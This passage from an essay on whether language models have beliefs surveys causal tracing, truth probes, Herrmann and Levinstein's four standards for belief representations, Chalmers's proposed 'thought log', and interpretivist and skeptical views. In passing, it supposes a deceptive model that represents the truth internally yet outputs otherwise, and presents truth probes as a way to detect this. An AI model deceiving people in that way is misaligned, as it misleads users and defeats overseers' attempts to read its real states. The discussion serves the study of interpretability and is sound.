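Both weights help to store both original facts, and the edit changes both weights, but the stored location of the Louvre is still Paris. The Louvre's vector is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's, so the part of the weights that stores the tower's location contributes nothing when the input is the Louvre. In this layer, one can therefore change one fact at a time and say which fact was active, even though the storage is fully distributed, so Clark's colour analogy does not always hold.

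Side effects arise when vectors overlap. Notre-Dame's vector overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome almost moves Notre-Dame there too. A layer with four units has room for only four vectors at right angles, so Network A probably could not keep 16 propositions apart in this way. A language model has far more room, but it also has far more facts to store, and its layers are not purely linear. Experiments have to determine how separable its facts are.

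### Looking for a mark of truth

Causal tracing starts with a particular fact, but researchers could instead look for a general difference between how a model processes sentences it treats as true and sentences it treats as false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call this an internal representation of truth. The model would mark each sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and use the mark to compute its output. If researchers could read the mark, they might be able to detect when a model was being deceptive.

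By 2023, researchers had proposed two main kinds of truth probe. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on the activations for sentences that people had labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". In 2022, Burns and colleagues had used logical consistency instead of labels. They looked for a pattern in the activations that assigned opposite truth values to a sentence and its negation. For example, if the probability of "Paris is in France" is 0.95, the probability of "Paris is not in France" should be 0.05.

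Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods and found that neither generalised reliably. Azaria and Mitchell's sentences had contained no negations. Their probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% of the time on negated sentences. Guessing would be right about half the time if true and false sentences were equally common. The probes still failed after some training on other negated sentences.

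The probes had presumably learned some property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Burns and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because negating a sentence changes other properties besides its truth. For example, if most Westerners believe that Paris is in France, they do not believe that it isn't. A pattern that tracked popular opinion would therefore also pass the test of logic.

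### Four standards for belief

To avoid such mistakes, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards. They hold that the better a representation meets these standards, the more useful it is to call it belief-like. The numbers in the examples below are made up and represent the probability the probe assigns to a sentence being true.

| Standard | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 for "Paris is the capital of France" and 0.1 for "Penguins can fly" | 0.5 for both |
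| Coherence | 0.9 for "The cup is to the right of the dog", 0.9 for "The dog is to the left of the cup" and 0.1 for the negation of either | 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 |
| Uniformity | The same direction separates true from false sentences about cities and about plants | The direction for cities is at right angles to the one for plants |
| Use | After researchers push the state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model recommends a newspaper for the rain | The model still recommends an umbrella |

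The accuracy standard applies only to questions that the model ought to get right and whose answers the researchers know, so it excludes free will and most of economics. One could require beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, but that is harder to test, and Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why a model succeeds.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so the two probabilities should add up to one. The same probe should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

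In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. The direction that separated true from false sentences differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because a representation that took a different form in every domain would be hard for people to find. Uniformity is therefore more a requirement for measuring beliefs than for having them. If a person's brain stored her beliefs about plants differently from her beliefs about cities, we would still say she had beliefs about plants.

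The use standard resembles Harding's criterion of the same name but is harder to test. A model that represents a subject as plural should output "are", but how it should use a true belief depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from representing the truth accurately, though their outputs would differ.

Ramsey and colleagues were looking for standing beliefs, which in a network would have to be in the weights. A truth probe reads the activity a sentence produces while the model processes it. This activity does not last, so even a representation that met all four standards would be a passing judgement, which philosophers distinguish from a standing belief. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at different times should be related.

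### A log of attitudes

Some later results concern concepts rather than beliefs. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the model used the concept of a spider, but it didn't show what the model took to be true about spiders.

Chalmers argues that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might represent either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The system's attitude to a proposition also matters. A model that believes banks often deny loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as a goal. Chalmers calls the attempt to identify such attitudes propositional interpretability.

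The long-term aim is a "thought log", a record of a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, the judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the new goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes p also believes "p or q" for every q. The log could therefore include only active attitudes or the most important ones. A more ambitious version would also show which attitudes led to which others.

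That extension brings back the problem about Clouseau. A plain log could list his beliefs that the hotel is closed and that the train has stopped running, no matter how his brain stores this information. A log of his reasons would have to record which belief he used. Chalmers holds that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought, but his version with reasons requires at least some of the separate causes that Ramsey and colleagues could not find in Network A.

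Chalmers presents the project as a new form of one that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1974. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and working out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows this much about a person, but researchers can know nearly everything about a network's weights and activations. They still need a theory that connects these with content. Chalmers relies on two principles that many theories share. The first is that a state's content depends on the information it carries, and the second is that it depends on how the system uses the state. He thinks the first works better for perception and the second for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that a complete theory will probably need both.

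He finds that every current method provides only part of what a log would need:

| Method | Advantage | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Shows that a state affects the answer | Handles one chosen fact at a time, and only beliefs |
| Probes | Show what information a state carries, and interventions can show its use | Need sentences whose truth is known, and do not obviously extend to goals |
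| Sparse autoencoders | Find features that nobody chose in advance | Find mostly concepts, not whole propositions |
| Written chains of reasoning | Are already in sentences and may mention goals | Often leave out or misdescribe what the model did |

Of the work he discusses, that of Feng and colleagues (2024) comes closest to a log of propositions. They used one probe to find names in a model's activity and another to find countries. A third probe determined which name belonged with which country, using a part of the activation space where the vectors for connected items have similar values. They could then recover propositions from a text about several people, such as that Greg lives in Italy. Unlike a list of active concepts, this method shows how the concepts are combined, but only for the kinds of proposition the researchers had built probes for.

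If content depends partly on the environment, as Putnam's example of water suggests, nobody can read it from a network's internal states alone. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment where they are available, or using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which would be enough for most purposes. The log could then be used to predict what the system does, but not to determine whether its states are about water itself.

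### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

All this work looks for beliefs inside the system. Interpretivists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, instead hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour. On this view, Network A's lack of separate states would be no reason to deny that people have beliefs, and a failed truth probe would be no reason to deny that a language model has them. Stich acknowledged that the argument he made with Ramsey and Garon had no force against someone who accepted a view like Dennett's.

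Herrmann and Levinstein thought behaviour was a poor guide to what language models believe. Economists can find out which of two events a person considers more likely by offering a choice of bets, but a model cannot receive the winnings and may not want them. Herrmann and Levinstein also pointed out that models had no bodies and did not plan far ahead. That point has weakened since models began using tools and carrying out long tasks, because their actions, as well as their answers, now provide evidence.

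A model's answers often vary with the wording of the question. If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, Chalmers thinks this suggests a false belief. If its answer keeps changing, it may have no stable belief, or something in between, as people sometimes do. An interpretivist can accept this but has more trouble with Clouseau, because he would behave the same way whichever belief he had used. Further questions might reveal a difference, but if nothing in his behaviour ever did, the interpretivist would have to say there was none.

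In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers also proposes a way to use the interpretivist's method without accepting interpretivism. He describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if one can interpret its behaviour as showing the corresponding belief. Interpretivists define belief this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the term useful for saying, for instance, that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare, without deciding whether it really believes anything.

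### The denial that language models believe anything

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more humanlike than they are. He argued that a basic language model does not really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein replied that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured people for having more surviving offspring, not for having true beliefs, but keeping track of the truth often helped them survive. It might likewise help a model predict text. This reply shows only that a language model could have beliefs.

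*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* divides its title question into whether a model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. It argues that language models meet important conditions from informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. But a representation of the weather is a belief about the weather only if it can guide action in the right way, so showing that a model has representations does not settle whether it has the dispositions that belief requires.

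*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a model's words have no meaning because the model cannot plausibly have the right kind of intentions, and that neither relying on other speakers nor having the right relations among concepts can make up for this. Chalmers's new terms do not answer this argument, because although a model may well have quasi-intentions, someone who thinks meaning requires real intentions will say that its words then have only quasi-meaning.
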